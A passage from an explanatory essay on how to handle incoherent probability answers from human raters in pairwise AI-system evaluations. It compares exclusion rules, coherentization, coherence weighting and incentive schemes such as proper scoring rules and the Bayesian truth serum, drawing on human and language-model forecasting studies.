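Errors of about 7 points would account for the whole loss in the image experiment, even if every rater understood probability. Errors of that size are plausible. In the judgments that Sundh and colleagues analysed, even answers that averaged 90% had a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points.

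Noise probably isn't the full explanation, though. Errors that average zero would have left the unfiltered totals near 100%, but the unfiltered answers were asymmetrical. Some raters probably gave high totals for another reason, such as judging whether a system was good instead of whether it was better. The raters' individual answers could show how common this was. If independent 7-point errors had caused all the exclusions, about three-quarters of the excluded raters would have failed on only one pair, and totals below 90% would have been as common as totals above 110%. Raters who misunderstood the question would tend to fail on several pairs.

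A real rater's errors may not be independent. The errors in her two answers cancel in the total if she gets the second answer by subtracting the first from 100, or if a temporary preference for X raises one answer and lowers the other. In both cases the table overstates the number of false exclusions. A rater who gives high percentages to every question makes two errors in the same direction, so she is more likely to fail on any one pair. But she will probably fail on the other pairs too, so the failures are concentrated in fewer people. If each rater's total were off by the same amount on all four pairs, 10-point errors would exclude 24% of raters instead of 67%.

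If all raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent and normal, those who pass the filter are no more accurate than those who fail. The total depends on the sum of a rater's two errors, while her average preference across both directions depends on the difference between them. For errors of this kind, the sum carries no information about the difference. No gain in accuracy then offsets the false exclusions, and cutting the sample from 54 to 29 simply increases the standard error by 36%. The filter can improve accuracy only if some raters are more careless or confused than others, so that a high total helps to identify them.

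### Careless raters who pass

The rule also fails to exclude many raters it should. Someone who answers 50% to everything without looking always passes, as does someone who makes up one number and subtracts it from 100 to get the other. A rater who gives each system a 20% chance also passes, although a total of 40% makes sense only if she thinks a tie is quite likely.

A person who types random numbers from 0 to 100 stays within the limit on 60% of pairs and has a 13% chance of passing all four. A coherent rater with 20-point errors has a 17% chance of passing all four. The rule therefore barely distinguishes honest effort from random typing when raters find the systems hard to tell apart.

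Looking for random typing may also be the wrong way to find spammers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two sets of ratings that included known spammers, meaning people who had failed the original researchers' quality checks. One set came from 123 people who labelled harmful language, and the other from 207 crowdworkers who answered questions about their work. Most spammers were indistinguishable from other raters, and those who stood out gave unusually repetitive answers, not random ones. The 110% rule never removes the rater who always says 50%, whose answers are closer to this repetitive pattern.

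A health survey described in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* used a rule that does catch such people. It excluded 23 respondents who gave the same value to all ten health states they judged, and 61 who valued the worst possible state at least as highly as the mildest one they saw. An SPA evaluator could also look for identical answers, but a rater who answers 50% eight times may honestly be unable to tell the systems apart. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as how long the rater spent reading.

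### Why confident raters are more likely to pass

The limit allows every rater 10 points of error, but raters near the ends of the scale need less. A rater who gives X a 95% chance should give Y 5%, so her second answer can be at most 5 points too low. People's answers also vary less near the ends of the scale. A rater who finds the systems equal has room for large errors in both directions.

Suppose half of the raters give X a 50% chance on average, with 20-point errors, and the other half give it 90%, with 8-point errors. All of them are coherent apart from these errors. About 17% of the undecided raters pass the coherence test on all four pairs, compared with 43% of the confident ones. Excluding everyone who fails raises the average preference for X, averaged over both directions of the question, from 70% to 79%.

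This is a rival explanation for the larger effects that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found. They believe the filter removed people with a poor grasp of probability. Under both explanations, the remaining raters would look more certain, so the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations. It would help to know how far the excluded and remaining raters' preferences were from 50%, and whether the excluded raters exceeded the limit by a lot on several pairs or only narrowly on one.

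Confidence and coherence can be related in AI models, but they need not be. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models for the probability that a label was correct and, separately, that it was not. One model, Jev, answers questions with probabilities instead of text. When its first answer was within 20 points of 50%, the sum of its two probabilities differed from 100% by 14.2 points on average. When the first answer was at least 40 points from 50%, the average error was only 1.8 points. The gap between the two groups of answers was smaller but still present when the researchers measured the errors in log-odds, which partly corrects for the limited room near 0% and 100%.

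The other model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed by about 27 to 33 points at every level of confidence when the researchers read its probabilities from its next-word predictions. People may resemble either model, so the link between confidence and passing needs a direct test on human raters. To check that confidence wasn't causing the difference in coherence, Li, He and Li also compared the two models on just the questions where their first answers were within 10 points of each other. An evaluator could match questions in a similar way to compare two groups of raters.

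### Whose preferences disappear?

This kind of selection can also change which system wins. Suppose 75 raters mildly prefer X and give it a 65% chance, while 25 strongly prefer Y and give X only 10%. The average for X is 51%. If 17% of the first group and 43% of the second pass the filter, as in the previous example, the average for X falls to about 39%. The filter turns a near tie into a clear lead for Y because Y's supporters are more confident and so pass more often.

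No one has published a test of this for SPA, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined how filtering affects ratings of harm in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgments.) They used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters didn't answer reversed questions, so the researchers measured inconsistency another way. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings, and counted a high ratio as inconsistent.

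The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average than those from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the full 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering.

The abstract also reports that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get their verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% apparently comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 of 150. If so, the filter itself changed 11% of the verdicts.

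Even that figure may be high for ordinary data, because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, where a small shift can flip the verdict. The analysis also doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed after removing a random half of the raters, which is the natural comparison.

The measure may favour raters who give similar scores to every prompt on a topic. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm at 90 looks consistent, while one who gives 20 to a request for help and 90 to a request for instructions looks less so, although she has good reason to separate them. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but some of the permissive raters may have made finer distinctions. The study is therefore better evidence that a filter can shift the result than that it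 removes the right raters.

Checking raters' backgrounds would probably not have revealed the shift, because age, education, income, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explained little or none of the inconsistency. The filtered group could therefore have much the same demographics as the original group but a stricter average view of harm. An evaluator who excludes raters should compare the preferences, as well as the demographics, of those kept and those excluded.

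Excluding people for a single lapse could remove almost every rater. Across a broad set of similar prompts, all 100 PluriHarms raters scored at least one pair 15 or more points apart, as did 1,388 of 1,396 raters in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Some of these prompts differed enough to deserve different scores, but others were identical. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one person's consistency, far more than the four checks in the image experiment. They also recommend reviewing flagged raters before excluding them.

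The 110% rule has one advantage over many other filters. It compares a rater only with herself, so someone with unusual taste can pass as easily as anyone else with the same confidence. Fleisig and colleagues found that filters based on agreement with other raters often removed dissenters instead of spammers. Once these filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, similarly criticizes agreement scores because researchers can raise them by dropping people who disagree. In simulations in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), a standard model of raters' competence identified competent people less accurately than one that allowed a majority and a minority to have different right answers.

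Health economists have debated the same question for longer. They often ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments, and include a choice with an obviously worse option to test whether answers are rational. In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) warn that removing people who fail such tests may delete valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose the worse option. One picked the more expensive programme and explained that it "costs less", which suggests carelessness, but most of the eight gave detailed reasons that the researchers did not consider irrational.

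SPA's check is stricter in one respect, since no unusual taste can justify a total above 100% for two outcomes that can't both be true. But a rater may have a clear preference and still express it badly as percentages. If she gives X 90% and Y 25%, the rule excludes her, although both answers favour X.

### Alternatives to a single strict limit

An evaluator who still wants to exclude people can choose a rule that makes fewer mistakes. The next table compares four rules over four pairs, again assuming independent errors. The 20-point limit in the last row is only an example.

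| Exclude a rater if | Coherent, 10-point errors | Coherent, 20-point errors | Types random numbers | Always gives both systems 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any total is above 110% | 67% | 83% | 87% | 0% |
| Any total is outside 90–110% | 93% | 99% | Over 99% | 100% |
| Her average total is above 110% | 8% | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| Her totals are more than 20 points from 100% on average | 3% | 59% | 87% | 100% |

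Adding a lower limit to the original rule makes the filter symmetrical and catches raters whose totals are far too low, but it also excludes almost every coherent rater who makes realistic errors. Averaging each rater's totals before applying the limit excludes far fewer coherent raters. Averaging is a reasonable way to find raters who consistently give high totals, but a rater with totals of 160% and 40% averages 100% and passes.

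Averaging the distances from 100%, as McKenzie did, avoids that problem. With the 20-point limit, this rule excludes as many raters who type random numbers as the original rule does, but only 3% of coherent raters with 10-point errors. It still excludes most coherent raters with 20-point errors, so a fixed limit can't suit every task. Like every rule in the table, it also fails to exclude people who always answer 50% or always subtract from 100.

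Rules that penalise low totals require a question that rules out ties. Otherwise, the evaluator would exclude people who correctly allowed for a tie.

The evaluator also needs to know how noisy the answers are before setting the limit. Li, He and Li measured this for Jev by asking every question twice. The variation between repeats would have made a coherent model miss 100% by 1.3 points on average. Jev missed by 6.4 points, so noise explained only a small part of its incoherence. A pilot study could measure noise in human raters by repeating a few questions in the same direction, but people may remember their earlier answers and so appear less noisy than they are.

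Reporting the results with and without the excluded raters is easier than finding an ideal exclusion rule. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of 161 people gave the same answer when a choice was repeated. The researchers ran their analysis without the people who had changed their answer, found that the relative importance of the treatments' features stayed the same, and kept everyone in the final model. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, the researchers tried excluding only the 16.6% of people who were inconsistent more than once, and this also made no notable difference.

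Ethayarajh and Jurafsky plotted the averages from the image experiment before and after filtering. The filter didn't change the winner, but it did change how strong the preference appeared. In a closer contest, the filter might decide the winner, and an evaluator who had seen both results could pick the one she preferred. She should therefore choose the exclusion rule before collecting any answers, and treat the result from all raters as the main one unless she has evidence that the excluded people were careless. She could also keep everyone but give less weight to the most incoherent raters.

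## Are coherent raters more accurate, and can their answers be repaired or weighted instead?

If a rater gives two percentages that sum to 130%, an evaluator doesn't have to exclude the rater. She can adjust the two answers until they sum to 100%, which researchers call coherentization, or give the rater's answers less weight, which they call coherence weighting. Both methods come from research on forecasts and factual questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) starts from the problem that averaging experts' probabilities works properly only if every expert is coherent and answers every question, and real experts may do neither.

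### Moving two answers to the nearest coherent pair

Let p be a rater's stated chance that X is better and q her stated chance that Y is better. On a graph with p on one axis and q on the other, all the coherent pairs lie on the line p + q = 1. Coherentization moves her answers to the nearest point on that line, which means taking half of the excess off each. Her repaired chance that X is better is

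p − (p + q − 1)/2 = (p + 1 − q)/2.

Suppose she answers 0.8 and 0.5. Their sum exceeds 1 by 0.3, so each answer drops by 0.15, to 0.65 and 0.35. The distance moved, √(0.15² + 0.15²) or about 0.21, measures how incoherent her answers were.

The formula is also the average of p and 1 − q, so an evaluator who asks in both directions and averages the results is already coherentizing. Averaging cancels anything that adds the same amount to both answers, such as a bonus for the system named first. It also reduces random error, from 20 points in each answer to about 14 in the repaired one, if the errors are independent. But repair doesn't correct excessive caution, because overly cautious answers still sum to 1.

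If one of the systems really is better, the repair is certain to reduce the total squared error of the two answers:

| Answers | Total squared error if X is better | Total squared error if Y is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The repair improves the score by 0.045 in both cases, the square of the distance moved. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both lie on the line and the repair moves at right angles to it. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves a more general result. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, as long as the scoring rule is "proper", meaning that people expect to score best by stating what they believe.

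The guarantee covers the two answers together, so one of them can still get worse. If X is better, moving 0.8 to 0.65 makes the first answer worse, and all of the improvement comes from the second. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one, because the method has no information about which answer was wrong.

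### Turning incoherence into a weight

A common rule gives each rater a weight of exp(−β × distance), where the evaluator chooses β. At β = 0 all raters count equally, and higher values reduce the weight of incoherent raters more. At β = 5, the rater who answered 0.8 and 0.5 gets exp(−5 × 0.21), or about 0.35, roughly a third of the weight of a coherent rater. Suppose the only other rater answers 0.4 and 0.6. The simple average of their repaired answers for X is 0.525, but the weighted average is 0.46, so weighting changes which system is ahead.

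Weights are gentler than the 110% rule, but they still penalize raters for noise. Suppose raters are coherent apart from independent, normally distributed errors of 20 points in each answer. At β = 5, their average weight after one pair is 0.52, and it varies between raters by chance, so the weighted average is only as precise as a simple average of 81% as many raters. Weighting in effect discards about a fifth of the sample for no gain, though the 110% rule would have removed 36%.

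Weighting, like exclusion, gives confident raters more influence. In the earlier example, exclusion cut the average for X from 51% to about 39%. Weights based on one pair would cut it to about 47%, which is a smaller distortion but still puts Y ahead of X.

The rule also shares two faults with some of the exclusion rules. It gives full weight to someone who always answers 50%, and a weight of only 0.35 to someone who answers 35% twice because she sees a 30% chance of a tie.

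### Tests on students and intelligence analysts

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined repair and weighting and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Two groups of psychology students, 30 in one and 28 in the other, judged the probability of four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The first group went through all the other topics before returning to the same one, while the second judged the four statements on each topic in a row.

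The weighted average was most accurate when the weights depended on whether a student's chances for Armstrong and Aldrin added up to their chance for "one of the two". A student who answers 50% every time misses by 50 points on that check. Adding a check on "Armstrong was" and "Armstrong was not", the kind SPA relies on, made the average less accurate, because students who had no idea answered 50% to both and passed.

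An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job, separated the effects of repair and weighting. The analysts read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 traits was in it. They estimated the chance that the man belonged to each tribe, the chance that he was friendly, and the chance that he was hostile. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, used a structured technique called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.

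| Average sum | Own method | Structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and hostile | 98% | 95% |
| All four tribes | 154% | 177% |

The researchers compared the analysts' tribe probabilities with those calculated by Bayes' rule, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31%. The analysts' answers were off by 23 points on average before repair and 15 after, a reduction of 35%.

Most of that reduction came from pulling the total down to 100%, which requires no knowledge of the tribes. The researchers also repaired randomly generated numbers, and the average error fell by about the same proportion, from 33 to 21 points. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% four times would have missed by 13.5 points, slightly less than the average analyst after repair.

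The benefit also depended on totals far above 100%, which two-way questions rarely produce. Repairing answers that sum to 130% can remove 0.045 from the total squared error, but repairing answers that sum to 95% can remove only 0.001. SPA asks two-way questions, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a 35% improvement from repairing the answers.

Weighting did not help the analysts' average. With β = 5, the weighted average was slightly less accurate than a simple average of the repaired answers, which missed by only 9 points when it included all 50 analysts. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, also found repair more dependable than weighting. Repair improved accuracy in every case, for forecasts as well as for events with known probabilities. Weighting could also help, but the size of the gain varied with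 how the researchers asked for probabilities and calculated the weights.

### Why weighting helps in some studies and not in others

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers and a second data set with three weighting rules, each at three strengths. They repaired all the answers first, so any further improvement came from the weights. On general knowledge, the best combination reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the second data set, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island, and the best combination reduced the error by 38.0%. Both figures are the best of many combinations, and the first rests on two groups of about 30 students, whom the researchers resampled to simulate groups of up to 100.

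Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why coherent people might be more accurate. In the turtle island problem, people had to combine the numbers they received by Bayes' theorem, and the reasoning that makes such answers consistent also makes them correct. On general knowledge questions, coherence can be a sign that a person knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100% for him, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for "one of the two", and will be coherent without thinking about probability.

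Neither reason applies well to the analysts. An analyst can give four probabilities that sum to 100% without reasoning correctly about the 12 traits, and everyone received the same facts, so there was no better-informed analyst whose answers could be given more weight. The researchers who ran that experiment suggest that repairing the answers had already captured most of the available benefit.

The order of the questions also matters. Weighting helped more in the group of students who saw related statements far apart. Anyone who knows the rule can make their answers consistent when related statements appear together, but when dozens of other questions come in between, the people who stay consistent are more often the ones who know the answer. The analysts gave their four tribe probabilities one after another, so they could more easily reach the correct total by arithmetic alone.

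Weights also tend to help less on questions other than the ones they were calculated from. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small for the group with spaced statements and close to zero for the other group. Fan and colleagues also found that weights helped more on the items used to calculate them than on unrelated ones. This suggests that coherence identified people who knew about a particular topic more than people with better judgment in general. On the turtle island, weights from one kind of question carried over better to another, probably because both kinds required the same theorem.

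Very strong coherence weights can make a group's answer less accurate. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. At β = 100, a group's answer could depend almost entirely on one such person. Larger groups were more likely to include one, and in one version of the task groups of 100 were slightly less accurate than groups of 25.

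On general-knowledge questions, strong weighting mostly gave more influence to students who were both coherent and certain. Those students were usually right, so the average improved. But a rater who is certain that writer A is better than writer E may just have strong tastes, and giving her more influence would not make the average a better measure of what people prefer.

An evaluator who wants to weight raters anyway should use a check that people can't pass by always answering 50%. With four writers, she could ask for the chance that each one is the best of the four. The answers of a rater who says 50% every time would total 200%, giving a distance of 0.5 and, at β = 5, a weight of 0.08. Careful raters' totals would also tend to exceed 100%, as support theory predicts for more than two options. This would do little harm if they all exceeded it by similar amounts, because only the ratios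 between weights affect the average.

### Measuring coherence with a separate test

Studies by the psychologist George Wright and others in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between how coherent and how accurate people were. Collins and colleagues blame small samples and a measure of coherence in which totals that were too high cancelled out totals that were too low. Later studies did find a link. For example, the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament also did better on tests of logical coherence.

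Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, built a questionnaire called the Coherence Forecasting Scale. It tests how well people apply rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%. Ho (2020) lists five features it measures: probabilities for two outcomes, probabilities for three outcomes, time horizons, spatial distances and probability intervals. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale also forecast better. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected, though this doesn't mean it predicted accuracy strongly.

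A separate test would avoid some of the problems with weights in SPA, because a rater's score would not depend on random errors in her answers about X and Y or on how strongly she felt about that pair. But the tournaments rewarded people for predicting events, and skill with probability is no reason to think that someone has better taste in stories. At most, it makes her percentage a more accurate report of what she thinks. Weighting by the score would also give more influence to people who are good with numbers, whose preferences may differ from everyone else's. It might be better to use the test to identify raters who need the question explained again.

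### Coherence and accuracy in language models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven language models related questions in separate sessions, so that they couldn't refer to their earlier answers. The questions were about invented situations whose true probabilities he could calculate. In one, newspapers with different track records report on whether a factory will close. Each model gave the chance of closure directly. It also gave the chance that a particular newspaper was careful, the chance of closure if that newspaper was careful, and the chance of closure if it was careless. These last three answers together imply a chance of closure, which should match the direct one.

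In all seven models, larger mismatches went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this link is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The mismatch also doesn't show which answer to trust. The implied answer was more accurate in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found that combining partial answers can even help one system and hurt another. Joy had two systems classify customer requests both directly and through broader categories. On one dataset, going through the categories lowered the accuracy of Jev, the model that answers in probabilities, by 22.9 percentage points and raised that of the other system, Laya, by 21.3.

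Comparisons between whole models show a closer link between coherence and accuracy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about 14 related events in the next day's stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by exploiting the contradictions in each model's forecasts. Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

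Checks on simple sums may catch only very bad forecasters, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. FutureSearch, which runs a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, also looks for implausible combinations of forecasts. If an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria, the numbers are consistent, but they imply that the target would almost certainly be Austria. FutureSearch had a model revise such forecasts. Across nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less revision tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This measure depends on the model's common sense, so it is not a pure test of coherence.

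Potash also found that simple sums were typically within 2 points of 100%, even in models with large mismatches elsewhere. But in forecasts that Yuan and colleagues collected from GPT-5.1, an older model, the probabilities of an event and its opposite had a sum that differed from 100% by about 22 points (the square root of the average squared difference). The model had searched the web separately for each question. So a sum check can still be very informative when a forecaster reaches each answer in a different way. The same may be true of a rater who thinks mainly about X's stories for one question and Y's for the other.

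Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing those forecasts. Moving them to the nearest coherent set reduced the average squared error by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% for asking ten times and averaging the answers. A second model, trained to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, reduced the error by 9.3%. An untrained model removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4.0%.

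The human equivalent of using the reasoning would be to show a rater her answers of 80% and 50% and ask her to think again. She may know which answer she gave carelessly, and the evaluator can't work that out with a formula. But she may also just change one number to correct the total, so the evaluator would also need to ask for her reasons.

### What could replace an answer key?

All of these studies scored people or models against an external standard, which was a historical fact, a calculated probability or an event that later happened. No such standard settles whether a reader should prefer writer A to writer E. Neither of the reasons that Collins and colleagues give for trusting coherent people applies directly to preferences, because no theorem leads to the right preference and there is no fact for an expert to know.

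Without an answer key, repairing raters' answers is easier to justify than weighting them, because repair gives a better report of a rater's own view whether or not anyone can check that view. Weighting gives some raters' preferences more influence than others', so an evaluator needs evidence that the favored raters' percentages are better.

One substitute is a comparison with a planted difference. Researchers could damage a known share of a set of stories, for example by removing their endings, and ask raters for the chance that the undamaged set is better. They could adjust the share to make the task as hard as a real comparison between similar systems. This would show whether coherent raters notice flaws more reliably, but not whether they report their tastes more accurately when two writers are merely different.

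Researchers could also score raters against other people's judgments, by asking each rater what share of readers will prefer X and then counting the votes of a separate group. The Substack article *the forecasting proficiency test* describes a related method in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say. Scoring forecasters this way evaluates them almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes. With preferences, however, it would measure how well a rater knows other people's taste, so someone with unusual taste could score badly even if she described her own perfectly.

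The rater's own later verdict is the test of accuracy that fits SPA best, because the theory treats her doubt as something that more reading should resolve. Researchers could have each rater read five stories by each of two writers and answer in both directions, with the two questions well apart. She would then read perhaps 20 new stories by each writer and say which writer she prefers. Repeating this with several pairs of writers would give each rater an accuracy score that doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. The verdict should come days later, without a reminder of her first answers, since she might otherwise stick to them to seem consistent. If raters whose answers sum to about 100% are no better than other raters at predicting their own verdicts, evaluators have no reason to give them more weight.

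## Can raters be rewarded for stating their true probabilities?

Exclusion, repair and weighting all deal with answers that raters have already given. An evaluator could also try to get better answers by paying raters more for honest percentages. Forecasting researchers have payment rules that do this in theory, but the rules need an outcome to compare each answer with.

### How a proper scoring rule works

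Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Her pay falls with the squared difference between the probability she states, r, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if not. If her real belief is p, her expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Nothing she says can change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r = p. She therefore does best by stating her belief, which is what makes this rule, the quadratic score, "proper". Charging her for the plain difference instead of the squared one would have a very different effect:

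| She believes 70% and says | Expected loss, squared difference | Expected loss, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain difference, she should claim to be certain.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* proves that a proper scoring rule also penalises incoherence, so an evaluator who could score both of a rater's answers would not need to reward coherence separately.

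The table also shows that the incentive to be exact is weak. Stating a probability 10 points away from her true one raises the forecaster's average penalty by only 0.01, or 5 cents of a $5 bonus. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about her average pay. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to say 50%, which brings a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, in which the answer affects the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. Honesty then gives the best chance of winning, however the person feels about risk.

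### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected a red or a blue urn. The researchers told students the chance that it was red, such as 80%, and then asked them for that chance. Anyone who wanted the best odds of winning the $8 prize only had to repeat the number:

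| Answer when the chance of red is 80% | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Every student heard that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning for each answer they considered, and this made them less honest. They gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a group that didn't see the chances. Only 15% of the informed group were right in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the other group. The informed group's errors tended towards 50%, and some wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize.

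A third group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Under the ordinary quadratic score, people also gave more wrong answers when they saw the payoffs (39.2%) than when they didn't (25.6%). Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, reports a similar result for a third rule, in which a random number decides whether the person bets on the event or on a lottery.

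Danz and colleagues' estimates imply that the pull towards the middle led people to state a known chance of 80% as about 71% on average, and a known chance of 70% as about 67%. The researchers also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Without the payoff figures, men were 15 points more confident of coming first than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. An evaluator who showed raters payoff figures might likewise miss a real difference between two groups of readers.

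This is a reason not to display the payoffs, but evaluators can still pay raters. The more honest group earned money under the same rule, and Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better answers than improper ones or no payment at all. An evaluator could promise raters that honesty pays best and offer the details on request. Only one of the 60 students who were offered the details asked for them. The researchers are uneasy about relying on incentives that work best when people don't see them. They suggest considering coarser questions, such as asking which outcome is more likely and paying only for a correct answer. For preferences, this would mean collecting plain votes again.

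### What could a preference be scored against?

Preference questions have no known correct answer, unlike questions about the colour of the urn, so the evaluator has to score the rater against something else. That choice determines which probability the rater should report.

An evaluator can score a rater's stated probability against another rater's vote, but the quadratic score then rewards predicting other people's preferences. A rater who is certain that Y is better, but expects 70% of raters to choose X, should answer 70% for X. If the evaluator instead pays raters for giving percentages close to each other's, they can all answer 50% without reading anything and collect the full bonus.

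Peer-prediction methods score raters by how their answers correlate with those of their peers, as Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. The methods try to avoid paying raters who agree only because they ignore the questions. One version takes how often two raters agree on the same comparisons and subtracts how often they agree on unrelated ones. Raters who always choose the first system agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest raters who agree on 80% of the same comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones score 0.3. But a rater with unusual taste might agree with her peers on only 30% of the same comparisons. Her honest answers would then score −0.2, and she could raise her score to 0.2 by reversing all of them.

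The guarantee that honesty is rewarded also applies only to average scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that it assumes each extra point is worth the same to a rater, which is false if, for example, only the top scorers get a bonus. They found no existing method that naturally avoids this assumption without making other strong ones, and they propose a new method that works when raters have only two possible impressions to report.

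The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, treats people with minority answers better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the payments that can encourage honesty when no correct answer is available. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She earns money for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for her answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares.

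Suppose a reader prefers Y and knows that most people don't. Her own taste is some evidence about other people's, so she expects 35% of readers to prefer Y, and she thinks those who prefer X expect only 25%. If she is right, the average prediction for Y will be about 28%. Voting for Y earns log(0.35/0.28), or about 0.22, while voting for X loses about 0.09. She therefore scores higher by reporting her real preference, even though she would score lower for it under a rule that simply rewarded agreement with other raters.

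This depends on other people answering honestly, on a large group, and on everyone learning from their own taste in the same way. If all readers already knew that exactly 35% preferred Y, the predictions would match the votes and either answer would score zero. The serum is also designed for a choice between a few options. To use it with percentages, an evaluator would have to group the answers into bands and ask each rater to predict how many people's answers fall into each. Few raters would understand the formula, so they would have to trust the evaluator that honest answers earn better scores.

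Researchers can also plant comparisons with a known answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing a user responses from two models, one known to perform better, and treating a preference for the better model's response as a sign of a good annotator. An evaluator could hide such comparisons among the real ones and apply the quadratic score to them alone. If raters couldn't tell which were which, they would do best to answer every comparison honestly. However, a rater who preferred the weaker model's response would lose money for saying so. A wide gap in quality would also make the planted comparisons easy to spot.

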